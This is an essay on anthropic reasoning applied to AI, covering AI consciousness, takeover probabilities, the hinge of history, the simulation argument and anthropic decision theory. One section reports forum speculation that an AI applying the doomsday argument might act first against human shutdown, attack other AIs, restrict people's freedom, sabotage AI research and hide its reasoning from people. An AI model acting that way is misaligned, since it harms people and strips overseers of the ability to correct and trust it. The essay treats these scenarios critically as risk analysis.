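There are several ways to accept that we are human and still expect a future full of AI. One is to suppose that the AIs will not be conscious. The forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* explores this idea but gives it little weight, and leans toward the view that anthropic reasoning is a poor guide to a civilization's future.

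A commenter on the post compares two equally likely worlds in which 10¹¹ humans create AI and the AI kills them. In one, the AIs are conscious and multiply to 10⁵⁰. In the other, they are never conscious. Under SSA, a human should favour the world with unconscious AI by 10³⁹ to one. The commenter thinks this is wildly overconfident, because if both worlds existed, half of all humans would live in each. Another commenter replies that only about one observer in 10³⁹ would be wrong. Both figures are correct, since the first is a share of humans and the second is a share of all observers.

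This would be a strange way to find out whether a machine is conscious. The answer presumably depends on how the machine works, but under SSA our confidence would also depend on how many copies people planned to make. We could be nearly certain that the machines would feel nothing if a company planned to build 10¹⁵ copies, but a plan to build ten would give us almost no evidence.

Other arguments against AI consciousness do not rely on counting. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that we may assume aliens with sophisticated behaviour are conscious, since otherwise we would be implausibly lucky to be conscious ourselves. They do not extend this assumption to machines designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Anil Seth goes further, arguing that consciousness is inseparable from biological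 life, a view summarized in *Only what is alive can be conscious*.

AIs might also be conscious but fall outside our reference class. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll describes a rule under which you count yourself only among observers who share your data. Our data include the fact that we are not from Jupiter, so under this rule we can't infer from our existence how many beings live there. Our data also include the fact that we are not AIs, so we couldn't infer how many AIs there are either.

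Leslie thought that we could include or exclude our much-changed descendants depending on which ones we wanted to ask about. Bostrom objects in *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, that different reference classes then give incompatible predictions. For example, someone with haemophilia will have been very early among haemophiliacs if the condition lasts as long as humanity does, but that hardly seems a reason to expect gene therapy to eliminate it soon.

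Alternatively, there may be only a few AIs, each very large. A single mind running on every computer in the galaxy would add just one observer to the 10¹¹ humans, so SSA would hardly penalize it, although Pereira's weighting would penalize it heavily. If SSA is wrong, as supporters of SIA believe, there is nothing to explain.

### What happens to the risk of a takeover

If AIs are not conscious, or do not belong to our reference class, we were certain to find ourselves human whatever they do, so this observation does not change the probability of an AI takeover. When the penalty does apply, it reduces the probability of conscious AIs living peacefully with us as much as that of conscious AIs killing us. In the following example, every future contains 10¹¹ humans, and any future with conscious AIs contains 10¹⁵ of them.

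| Future | Probability before the update | SSA, with conscious AIs in the class | SIA, or SSA with only humans in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligent AI | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Humans and conscious AIs live in peace | 40% | 0.008% | 40% |
| Conscious AIs take over | 10% | 0.002% | 10% |
| Unconscious AIs take over | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The total probability of a takeover is 20% in every column. With other starting figures, SSA would lower it if we expected conscious AIs mainly in takeovers, and raise it if we expected them mainly in good futures. So Pereira's argument is about how many conscious AIs there will be, and has no fixed implication for how dangerous AI is.

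The table assumes the same number of humans in every case, so it leaves out the ordinary doomsday argument. If only humans are in the reference class and a takeover would end human births early, SSA raises the probability of a takeover, as it does for anything else that would end them early.

### Reasoning without settling what is conscious

Brewer and colleagues argue that we often don't need to decide which beings are conscious. On their view, a reference class is a set of things that a sample can represent, and those things need not have minds. We can use data about one rock to draw conclusions about rocks in general. Similarly, we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs, ants or language models are conscious.

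For questions about consciousness itself, they regard being a conscious human as weak evidence that humans are a large proportion of conscious beings. How weak depends on the hypotheses being compared. If every proportion is equally likely beforehand, the probability that humans are the majority rises only from 50% to 75%. But the same evidence favours the hypothesis that all conscious beings are human by 10,000:1 over the hypothesis that only one in 10,000 is. We can therefore set consciousness aside when asking how long humans will last, but not when asking Pereira's question.

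Choosing a reference class is also difficult when researchers assess directly whether a machine is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability that an AI system is conscious from a set of indicators. The estimate could in principle start from the proportion of similar systems that are conscious, but it is contentious whether "similar" should cover all computers, all complex machines or something narrower. The researchers avoided the problem by treating the language models of 2024 as a single system.

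### An AI that counts its own kind

Recent forum posts discuss what an AI would conclude if it applied the doomsday argument to AIs. Suppose the total number of AIs that have ever existed doubles every six months. An AI that used SSA and counted only AIs would be 95% confident that the final total will be less than 20 times the present one. If the doubling continued, the total would pass this limit in about 26 months, so the AI would expect AIs to die out, or at least stop multiplying so fast, before then.

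The posts suggest that this belief could make an AI dangerous. If it wanted to survive, it might expect humans to shut it down, and so decide to act first. It might also attack other AIs because it believed they were using up a limited supply of places for observers. A well-meaning AI that counted humans and AIs together might greatly overestimate the risk of extinction, then restrict people's freedom or sabotage AI research to prevent it. It would also have a reason to hide its thinking from people who would reject the argument.

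The idea of limited places resembles Olum's plan to prevent a supernova by promising to colonize space if it happens. Few people would trust such a plan, but an AI might. The posts also describe a hypothetical AI that uses SIA to conclude that microbes must be conscious because there are so many. This misuses SIA. The AI knows it is not a microbe, so the number of microbes cancels out, as the number of chimpanzees did in Olum's example.

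The choice of reference class could also make humans and AIs disagree for no good reason. Suppose there have been 10¹⁰ conscious AIs so far, and the final total will be either that or 10¹⁵. An AI that counts only AIs will favour the smaller total by 100,000:1, while a human who counts only humans will not favour either. If both count everyone, they will both favour the smaller total by about 9,000:1. Under SIA they also agree, and neither changes their initial odds.

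All of this is highly speculative. One post multiplies eight guesses to reach a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which its author warns could be wrong by orders of magnitude. One guess is a 10% chance that the doomsday argument is valid for AIs. But an AI could act on the argument even if it is invalid, and leaving out that factor raises the result to about 1%. On the other hand, an AI that had read about the doomsday argument would probably have read the objections too, and could learn more about its prospects from its developers' plans than from its place in a sequence. Developers could ask their models what they think of the argument, although, as with Mythos 5, the answers might not predict what a model would do.

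## Whether living at a decisive time is evidence against itself

Some people expect AI to settle humanity's whole future within a few decades. AI systems far more capable than people might destroy humanity, or they might let whoever controls them fix the values of a civilization that fills the galaxy for billions of years. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly wrote that "We live during the hinge of history". He thought the next few centuries would be the most dangerous, because our descendants could later spread to other planets.

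Living at a decisive time would make us very unusual. Suppose 100 trillion people will ever live, and the ten billion who live through the dangerous period have more influence over the future than anyone else. Someone picked at random from all of history would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. We may be among them by chance, but the low odds might also be a sign that fewer people will live after us than we think, or that we have less influence over the future than we think.

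### Importance in place of birth rank

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) argues that the improbability of living at a decisive time should make us expect humanity to end soon. The reasoning is the same as in the doomsday argument, but with our importance in place of our birth rank. A person's importance is the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to them could make to the total value of human history, so someone who could reduce the risk of extinction is important even if they do nothing.

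Suppose ten billion people live through the dangerous period, and only they are as important as we are. If humanity dies out in that period, about 100 billion people will ever have lived, and 10% of them will have been this important. If humanity survives, the total is 100 trillion and the share is 0.01%. Under SSA, our importance is therefore evidence for early extinction by a factor of 1,000. Someone who began 95% confident of a long future would end up 98.1% confident of early extinction.

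SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument, but Mogensen thinks it cannot also cancel this one. SIA first multiplies the odds of the long future by 1,000. Learning that you are here now brings the odds back to where they started, because exactly one person occupies your place and time whether the future is short or long. Your place and time also imply that you were born before all the extra people in the long future, so learning your birth rank adds no evidence. But they do not imply that you are important. Mogensen concludes that your importance is further evidence, and that using SIA to cancel it as well would be double counting.

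This last step looks mistaken. Once you know that you are one of the 100 billion people who exist under either hypothesis, your chance of being one of the ten billion important ones is 10% under both. Discovering that you are important therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, even though you could not have deduced it. So someone who uses SIA should stay at 5% for early extinction. Someone who uses only SSA reaches 98.1% from either birth rank or importance, and the other fact then adds nothing.

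Mogensen also considers two ways to avoid the conclusion. The first, that people in every century face about the same risk, still makes a long future unlikely, because at a 15% risk of extinction per century humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting another 450 years. The second, which Mogensen leans toward, is that we can do almost nothing about the risk. Most later people would then be about as important as we are, so our importance would no longer suggest a short future. This would not help someone who relies on SSA alone, because the doomsday argument from birth rank also applies to people who cannot affect the risk.

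### Doubting our influence instead

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) uses the same improbability to argue that we are probably less influential than we seem. He calls a time influential if spending a given amount of money or effort directly, instead of investing it, would do a lot of expected good. If the hypothesis is, for example, that we are among the million most influential of the 100 trillion people who will ever live, its prior under SSA is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take a likelihood ratio of about ten million. By comparison, MacAskill estimates that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides a ratio of about 3.

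We can reasonably believe something that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but we still believe the order we see when someone deals them. If the cards came out in perfect order, however, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks our apparent place at the hinge of history is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning could plausibly explain why we seem to be there. We notice what is happening around us more easily than what might matter in a thousand years. People who want more work on extinction risks also have a motive to exaggerate them. The Chinese philosopher Li Si made a similar claim about his own time more than 2,000 years ago, when he told his ruler that the chance to conquer his rivals was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

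MacAskill also argues from the growth of knowledge. An altruist in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and would have done better to leave money to us. If knowledge keeps growing, people in the future should be better placed to do good than we are. But they would not be more influential if AI had already settled the most important questions.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes a long future, whereas Parfit thought our survival was in doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least 10% × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a future with a trillion trillion people is one in a million trillion, 13 orders of magnitude lower. Mogensen argues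 that we should average the probability over all possible sizes of the future, and small futures contribute most to that average.

This is correct, but nearly all of the higher probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. It remains just as improbable that we are both extremely influential and followed by a vast future. Someone who accepts this prior and is sure of our influence will therefore expect a short future, as in Mogensen's earlier argument.

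### When specific evidence is enough

A lottery winner who checks the numbers should believe the result despite the low prior, because losers hardly ever see their own numbers announced. Whether we should believe that we live at the hinge of history likewise depends on how often people who did *not* live then would have evidence like ours.

MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), suggests that people in about one century in a hundred might have evidence that they live at a decisive time. The founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars must all have seemed decisive at the time. If people living at the most influential time were certain to have such evidence, the likelihood ratio would be 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

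Some of our evidence that we live at a decisive time is much more specific than a general impression that the times are momentous. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even 2% growth could not last for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to account for 10¹⁹ times today's world output. So if humanity lasts, only a small share of all people will live through growth this fast, or while everyone is still on one planet. MacAskill accepts that these facts should greatly raise our estimate of our own influence, though not enough to make it likely that we are the most influential people of all.

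A worked example shows how much such facts could raise the probability that our generation is the most influential. Suppose humanity will have 10,000 generations of ten billion people each, one of which is the most influential. The prior probability that it is ours is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that ten generations live through the period of fast growth, and that the most influential generation has a 10% chance of being one of them. A random generation has only a 0.1% chance, so finding ourselves in that period is 100 times as likely if ours is the most influential. This raises the probability to about 1%. If our evidence about AI is 20 times as likely for the most influential generation as for another of the ten, the probability rises to about 17%. If it is only three times as likely, the probability rises to about 3%.

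A low prior therefore does not settle the question, and the answer depends heavily on how good the evidence about AI is. In 2020 MacAskill could fairly describe the case as informal argument without much data behind it. AI systems have since become far more capable, but this is stronger evidence that very powerful AI will arrive soon than that its arrival will determine everything that follows.

The example also assumes a long future. Finding ourselves so early in history would count against that assumption under SSA but not under SIA.

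### Whether any view makes our time ordinary

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says that the strangeness of living at such a time was probably the main reason for years of scepticism about claims like these, but came to think that the alternatives are strange too. Even if our descendants settle the galaxy only after 500 years, or 100,000, we would still be living at the very start of its change from almost lifeless to full of life, because those dates are too close together to tell apart on a timeline of billions of years.

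To avoid this, you would have to be confident that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks it more likely than not that something will prevent it, such as extinction or physical limits on space travel, but does not see how anyone could be nearly certain. Even an AI that destroyed humanity might settle the galaxy itself.

Ten billion years contain 100 million centuries, of which only 1,000 fall in the next 100,000 years. So anyone who expects our descendants to settle the galaxy within that time already accepts a factor of 100,000, which is most of the coincidence. This is a good reply to people who believe in such a future but reject forecasts about AI just because they make our time special. However, evidence about which century is decisive must still overcome the remaining factor of 1,000. The reply is also less effective against someone who relies on SSA, who will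 consider a future without space settlement more likely because it makes our place in history ordinary.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

We might also be in a simulation of a decisive time, which would make our situation less special than it looks. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, assumes that a computer running a sufficiently detailed model of a human brain would be conscious. Simulating everything humans have ever experienced might take up to 10³⁵ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could do this in about a ten-millionth of a second. Bostrom calls a civilization with such technology "posthuman", and a simulation of its own past an "ancestor simulation".

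Among all the people with experiences like ours, the simulated share is

(f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our stage that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number each interested civilization runs. The 1 stands for a civilization's unsimulated history.

| Become posthuman (f_P) | Interested (f_I) | Simulations each (N) | Simulated share |
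|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1 million | 9% |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 million | 9% |

Since N could be enormous, the share is close to 100% unless f_P or f_I is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true.

1. Almost no civilizations at our stage become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run many ancestor simulations.
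3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument does not say which, and Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among them.

Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from "nearly everyone like us is simulated" to "we are probably simulated". If nothing in your experience shows whether you are simulated, your probability of being simulated should equal the share of people like you who are simulated. The prisoner in the dungeon reasoned the same way about the colour of the cells. The principle doesn't specify whether to favour worlds with more people or fewer, so supporters of SSA and SIA can both accept it.

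### Two objections

One difficulty is that our experience may show that we are not simulated. Suppose future historians simulate our century nine times, but none of the simulations includes Alice's kitchen, because no record of its contents survives. If her ordinary beliefs about the world are right, Alice can look around her kitchen and conclude that she is in the original century.

Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger in versions that don't rely on empirical assumptions, such as how much computing power advanced civilizations will have. We can ask what Alice should have expected before seeing any of the world, instead of starting from her beliefs about it. Her kitchen was no more likely to appear in the original century than in any one of the nine simulated ones, so seeing it leaves her 90% confident that she is simulated.

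This repairs the argument, but the same reasoning can go much too far. Suppose all our evidence suggested that simulations are impossible. We could still imagine a larger world containing a trillion simulated people who see the same misleading evidence. Unless we gave that world a very low prior probability, the number of people in it would outweigh all our evidence, as it did for the presumptuous philosopher.

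Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, accepts that simulated people could be conscious but defends Bostrom's second alternative. Simulated people might build simulations of their own, and the people in those might do the same. Every level runs on the same computers in the original world, whose power is finite. Starting a simulation could therefore overload those computers, or lead someone at a lower level to shut everything down. A civilization that could not rule out being simulated would have a strong reason not to start one.

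This caution would make us unlikely to be simulated only if almost every civilization shared it. If one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, and each one interested in running simulations runs a billion, the simulated share would be 50% even if only one posthuman civilization in 100 million were interested. A civilization could also avoid the danger by stopping its simulations before the people in them could build their own. That would weaken Harris's argument, but anyone in a simulation would then risk having it stopped.

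### Living at the dawn of AI

The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* argues that people who work on advanced AI have an extra reason to think they are simulated. Very few people in an unsimulated history would be among the first to influence the creation of a superintelligent AI. But a superintelligence might want to know what other AIs exist in the universe, and might simulate the origins of many possible AIs to find out, which would mean running the thoughts of the most influential people many times.

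Suppose that 100 billion people have lived, and that 1,000 of them were the first to work on advanced AI. Suppose also that two possible worlds are equally likely beforehand. One has no simulations, and the other has 1,000 simulations of everyone plus a million more of only the AI researchers.

| Rule | A farmer's probability of being simulated | An AI researcher's |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference within each world only | 50% | 50% |
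| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 50% | 99.9% |
| SIA | 99.8% | 99.9998% |

In the first row, nearly everyone in the second world is simulated whatever their job, so the extra simulations barely matter. Under SSA they matter a lot, because AI researchers are 1 in 100 million people in the first world and 1 in 100,000 in the second. SIA gives the researcher the same additional factor of 1,000, but even the farmer is already almost certain.

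So the step is valid under either standard rule if simulators are especially interested in the origins of AI. Without the extra million simulations, working on AI would not be evidence. The post admits that its reasons for expecting this interest are shaky, and one reader doubted that a superintelligence would waste resources on simulating inefficient human minds. Another pointed out that everyone is special in some way. A champion chess player could argue just as well that simulators must love chess. The creation of AI is a better candidate than chess because it might matter to the simulators, but that is a guess about minds we know nothing about.

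### Simulations and the late filter

Simulations also affect Grace's argument that SIA makes a late filter likely. Her first world had ten civilizations at our stage and her second had 10,000, but only one civilization expanded in each. SIA favoured the second world by 1,000:1.

Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, replies that most observers in our apparent situation might be simulated. Suppose the expanding civilization in each world runs a million simulations of civilizations at our stage. The first world then contains 1,000,010 civilizations that seem to be in our position, and the second contains 1,010,000. SIA now favours the second by only 1.01:1.

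SIA gives much less weight to the hypothesis that the filter is so strong that nobody expands, because there would then be no one to run the simulations. Xu supposes that a galaxy settled by an expanding civilization might contain a trillion times as many simulated observers like us as a galaxy full of civilizations that never expand. SIA would then favour expansion by a trillion to one. Once there are enough expanding civilizations to use most of the available resources, SIA gives little reason to prefer one estimate of how many others fail over another.

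Xu does not endorse SIA, but anyone who uses it to predict a late filter seems committed to applying it to simulations too.

Xu's argument is of limited use for estimating risk because it works by making us almost certain that we are simulated. If we assume we are not, only the ten civilizations in the first world and the 10,000 in the second are relevant, and the odds for the late filter return to 1,000:1. The argument therefore removes the pessimistic conclusion that SIA supports about civilizations in general, but not about our own if we are not simulated.

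### What being simulated would change

Bostrom thinks that if we are simulated, ordinary science is still the best guide to what will happen in our world. An AI that would deceive its developers in the original history would also deceive them in a faithful copy. Tests would therefore predict the behavior of AI systems as well as before, and we would have no general reason to change our estimate of the chance that these systems escape control.

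If we are simulated, our history could also end because the simulators stop the simulation. Bostrom notes that simulating a posthuman civilization might take too much computing power, in which case the simulators would probably stop when we were about to become posthuman. Suppose you are 30% confident that we are simulated, and you think simulators would stop half of all such simulations as very powerful AI arrived. That adds a 15% chance of the world ending at about that time, and making AI safer would not reduce it.

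If we are simulated, it also follows that someone or something got past our stage. Bostrom says we may hope that we are simulated, because this would make it less likely that civilizations like ours usually die out before getting that far. But an AI that simulates us to study how AIs arise may have destroyed its own makers, so its existence would not show that people usually survive the creation of AI.

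The biggest change might be to how much is at stake. Carlsmith points out that simulation arguments cast doubt on the idea that we live very early in a civilization that will one day fill the universe. If the simulators were going to stop our world before it could spread into space, an AI catastrophe would still kill everyone in it, but it would not deprive us of a future in space.

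## Whether risk estimates and decisions should be adjusted

Most estimates of the risk from AI come from surveys, forecasts and arguments about how AI could do harm, and make no use of anthropic reasoning. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI.

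Language models give similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in a survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and they disagreed much less than the researchers did. But the models learned from human writing, so their answers are not much of an independent check.

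### Multiply the estimate or leave it alone

If you estimate the risk at 10%, one option is to treat your place in history as further evidence and multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio your theory gives. Under SSA, the doomsday argument's factor of 1,000 would raise your 10% to 99%, and another forecaster's 3% to 97%. The choice of theory would then affect both estimates far more than anything either of you knows about AI.

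The survey question also combines two outcomes that SSA treats very differently. Suppose your 10% is made up of 5% for extinction and 5% for a future where humanity is permanently disempowered but still numerous. After the update, the probability of extinction is about 98% and that of disempowerment is about 0.1%.

The other option is to follow Thomas and leave the estimate alone, because it already takes your place in history into account. A supporter of SSA could reply that forecasters have used the date only to work out which dangers they face, and have not asked how surprising it is to be alive so early. The two sides disagree about whether there is anything more to ask.

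### One choice for every copy

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) tries to avoid this dispute by asking what to do instead of what to believe. In anthropic decision theory, you use the probabilities an outside observer would give and choose whatever would be best if everyone whose decision is linked to yours chose the same way.

Take Sleeping Beauty again, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. At each awakening, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she will make the same decision at both. If she pays x, she loses x once after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails. If she cares about the total, her expected gain is

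½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay anything up to 67p. That is what someone using SIA would pay, because SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, the second gain after tails adds nothing, and the sum is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

so she should pay no more than 50p, as someone using SSA would. Both versions of Beauty agree that the coin is fair. They disagree only about how much a second gain matters.

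People with different ethical views differ in the same way. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing, bet as SIA recommends, and average utilitarians bet as SSA recommends. Selfish people could bet either way. Suppose heads creates either Beauty or her exact copy, Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares about whichever copy exists after heads, she will pay up to 50p. If she cares only about her own body, she has nothing to lose in the world where only Snow White exists, so she will pay up to 67p. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept.

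Average utilitarians also face a form of the reference class problem, but they must decide whom to care about rather than whom to count as an observer like themselves. If Beauty's average includes ten other people outside the experiment, the most she would pay rises from 50p to 65p, and with billions of others it is almost 67p.

People who are not copies of each other can also link their decisions, provided that believing in the link makes it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If both believe they will make the same choice, they will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. Believing they will choose differently would lead both to betray, making that belief false. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts a link that belief makes true with anyone else who would also accept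 it.

### Two coupons

Armstrong's version of the doomsday argument also uses coupons. Event X has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival. Event Y has the same probability but is unrelated to survival. You choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. The number of people who ever live will be Ω if X happens and a smaller number, ω, if it doesn't.

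An average utilitarian divides the pound by the number of people who ever live, so the coupons are worth

X coupon: p/Ω

Y coupon: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

If p is ½ and the totals are 2×10¹⁴ and 2×10¹¹, the Y coupon is worth about 500 times as much as the X coupon. Someone who used SSA to update on their birth rank would have the same preference, because they would give X a probability of 1 in 1,001 and Y still a probability of 1 in 2. A total utilitarian doesn't divide the pound by anything, so both coupons are worth 50 pence to them, as they would be to someone using SIA.

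The average utilitarian seems to fear extinction because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people, but still thinks that X has an even chance of happening. So anthropic decision theory leaves a 10% estimate of AI risk at 10%, whatever your ethics.

Anthropic Decision Theory can still change how much you should do about the risk. *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory* (Armstrong, 2015) applies it to Grace's argument for a late filter. Suppose the filter is equally likely to be early, in which case we are the only civilization at our stage, or late, in which case there are 1,000. A civilization that faces a late filter will be destroyed with probability p unless it pays for protection, and survival is worth B. If you care only about your own civilization, you should pay up to Bp/2. If you are a total utilitarian who cares about all the civilizations, and your decision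 is linked to theirs, you should pay up to 0.999Bp, as if you were almost certain that the filter is late.

The effect is larger if a late filter looks unlikely. At a starting probability of 1%, the most you should pay rises 91-fold, from 0.01Bp to 0.91Bp. Armstrong rightly stresses that this comes from total utilitarian preferences and that the danger itself is no greater, but it is still a large increase in spending. The increase depends on caring about distant civilizations as much as our own and on believing that they will decide as we do, and few people accept both.

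### When huge futures stop dominating

Total utilitarians often argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else because so many people could live in the future. Mogensen quotes Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. One way to reach that figure is to multiply 10¹⁶ possible future people by the 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk.

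SSA undermines this argument. A future with N people has N times as much at stake as a future with one person, but SSA multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to 1/N, so the two factors cancel. For example, if the total number of people who ever live is equally likely to be 10¹², 10¹⁶ or 10²⁰ before the update, all three possibilities contribute equally to the expected stakes after it.

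| Total number of people | Share of expected people without the 1/N penalty | Probability with the penalty | Share of expected people with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.000001% | 99.99% | 33% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.01% | 0.01% | 33% |
| 10²⁰ | 99.99% | 0.000001% | 33% |

The penalty makes all three futures matter equally, instead of only the largest, and cuts the expected total from about 3×10¹⁹ people to about 3×10¹².

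Hanson has proposed a similar penalty on the hypothesis that you can affect a very large number of people. He was responding to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over some money. According to *Pascal's Muggle*, the penalty would make the threat's importance proportional to the strength of the evidence for it, however many lives the stranger mentions. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe would likewise depend on the evidence that we can prevent one, and would be no stronger if the future could hold 10⁵⁰ people instead of 10¹⁶.

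If large and small futures matter equally, we can choose between them on practical grounds. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering compares helping people now with trying to help a future that would be 1,000 times as large. The penalty cancels the difference in size, so if there is only a 1% chance that we can predictably influence the distant future, helping people now is 100 times as valuable.

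A later addition to the essay reverses this result. There may be many civilizations, and we don't know what share of them last a long time. If every share is equally likely beforehand, the odds against our being in a long-lived civilization are about 6:1 instead of 1,000:1, because those civilizations have so many members. The far future then takes priority by 1,000 × 1% ÷ 6, or about 1.7 to 1. So even among people who accept SSA, the priority of the far future depends on what they assume about aliens.

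### What is left of the case for preventing an AI catastrophe

SSA can also make precautions seem almost useless. Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 5%, and that humanity will have the long future of 2×10¹⁴ people if it survives. Once SSA multiplies the odds of extinction by 1,000, the programme lowers the risk only from 99.1% to 98.1%. Reducing Suffering concludes that, in general, the more people an action would add to the future, the less likely it is to succeed. The reasoning is the same as in Olum's plan for preventing a supernova, and it is just as hard to believe.

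However, the SSA penalty applies to a vast later population, not to the survival of people alive today. If we avoided an AI catastrophe and humanity died out from some other cause a few centuries later, the total number of humans ever to live would still be small, so the penalty would be slight.

The danger to the eight billion people alive today is enough to justify a lot of work on AI safety. If a $10 billion programme took a tenth of a percentage point off the risk that AI kills them all, it would save eight million lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. *On longtermism, Bayesianism, and the doomsday argument* reaches a similar position. It considers a rule that gives future people less weight the further away they are, but holds that AI is a danger to many people alive now.

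The 1/N penalty makes the most difference to very small reductions in risk. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save, in expectation, only 80 of the people alive today. Someone who thinks that such a reduction is worth 100 million lives is relying almost entirely on the future being huge, and therefore on the penalty not applying.

### Values in place of beliefs

Anthropic decision theory turns a dispute about probability into a dispute about ethics, which may be no easier to settle. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to maximize total or average wellbeing, and many reject both. Average utilitarianism is especially awkward to apply to extinction. Armstrong notes that an average utilitarian will want future generations to exist only if they would be happier than average. That judgement is likely to matter more than any anthropic effect. But anyone deciding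 how much to spend on preventing extinction already needs a view about the value of future people, so the theory doesn't add a new ethical question.

Another objection is that the theory doesn't tell Beauty how confident to be that the coin landed tails. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that beliefs about the world should not depend on whether one is selfish or altruistic, and that we would still need beliefs if we made only one decision in our lives. Armstrong answers that the question is ambiguous. If the experiment runs 100 times, the coin will land tails in about half of the runs, but about two thirds of the awakenings will occur in those runs. A later post, *Anthropic probabilities answering different questions*, returns to his claim that anthropic probabilities have no right answer.

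This is a reasonable answer about Beauty, but it is less satisfying when the question is whether humanity will survive. That question has a true answer, which people may want to know even if they have nothing to bet. Anthropic decision theory gives them only the ordinary estimate, which supporters of SSA reject.

Combining the two approaches can also lead to double-counting. Suppose Beauty first uses SIA to raise the probability of tails to 2/3, then doubles her gain after tails because she will buy two coupons. She will pay up to 80p for each coupon. At that price she loses 80p after heads and gains 40p after tails, an average loss of 20p per experiment. Similarly, someone who has used SIA to become confident of a late filter should not then multiply the benefits of protection by the number of linked civilizations.

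The post defending anthropic updating accepts that Beauty would be wise to commit on Sunday to refusing such a price, but holds that if she has made no commitment, she makes no mistake by acting on what she believes when she wakes up. That defence is consistent, but it would be a strange basis for public policy, since governments can commit in advance.

Xu reports that he and Shulman prefer approaches close to Armstrong's, partly to avoid what he calls "self-destructive anthropic confusions".

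### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Nobody can be certain which of these theories is correct, and they can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose you can either save a million people today or reduce the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. Without the penalty, the second option is worth 100 million lives. With SSA's penalty, it adds only about 200,000 people in expectation, however large the future might be, if the starting risk is 10% and an early extinction would come after 2×10¹¹ people have lived.

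If you average over the theories, you should choose the second option as long as you are at least 1% confident that there should be no penalty. If the future could hold 10²⁰ people, a confidence of one in a million would be enough. Reducing Suffering similarly recommends acting as though the future might be extremely important, in case the doomsday argument is wrong.

Averaging across theories lets the one with the highest stakes determine the decision nearly every time, however little you believe it. Carlsmith points out that SIA makes one certain of an infinite universe, and that the possibility of affecting infinitely many people would then outweigh every finite benefit, including the survival of humanity. There is no generally accepted way to compare infinite benefits, so averaging would make the decision depend on a theory under which we cannot rank the options.

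Rejecting the 1/N penalty doesn't always make our extinction a greater loss, either. SIA removes the penalty, but in Cook's simulations it also implies that other civilizations would eventually settle most of the space we left empty, which makes the overall loss smaller.

Carlsmith advises investigating these arguments seriously but being slow to let them decide anything important, especially when they conflict with common sense. He favours actions that also look good on ordinary grounds, such as making the transition to advanced AI go well. He also hopes that humanity will become wise enough to settle such questions later, but acknowledges that if we are in a simulation, or if most civilizations at our stage fail, there may be no wiser descendants to settle them.
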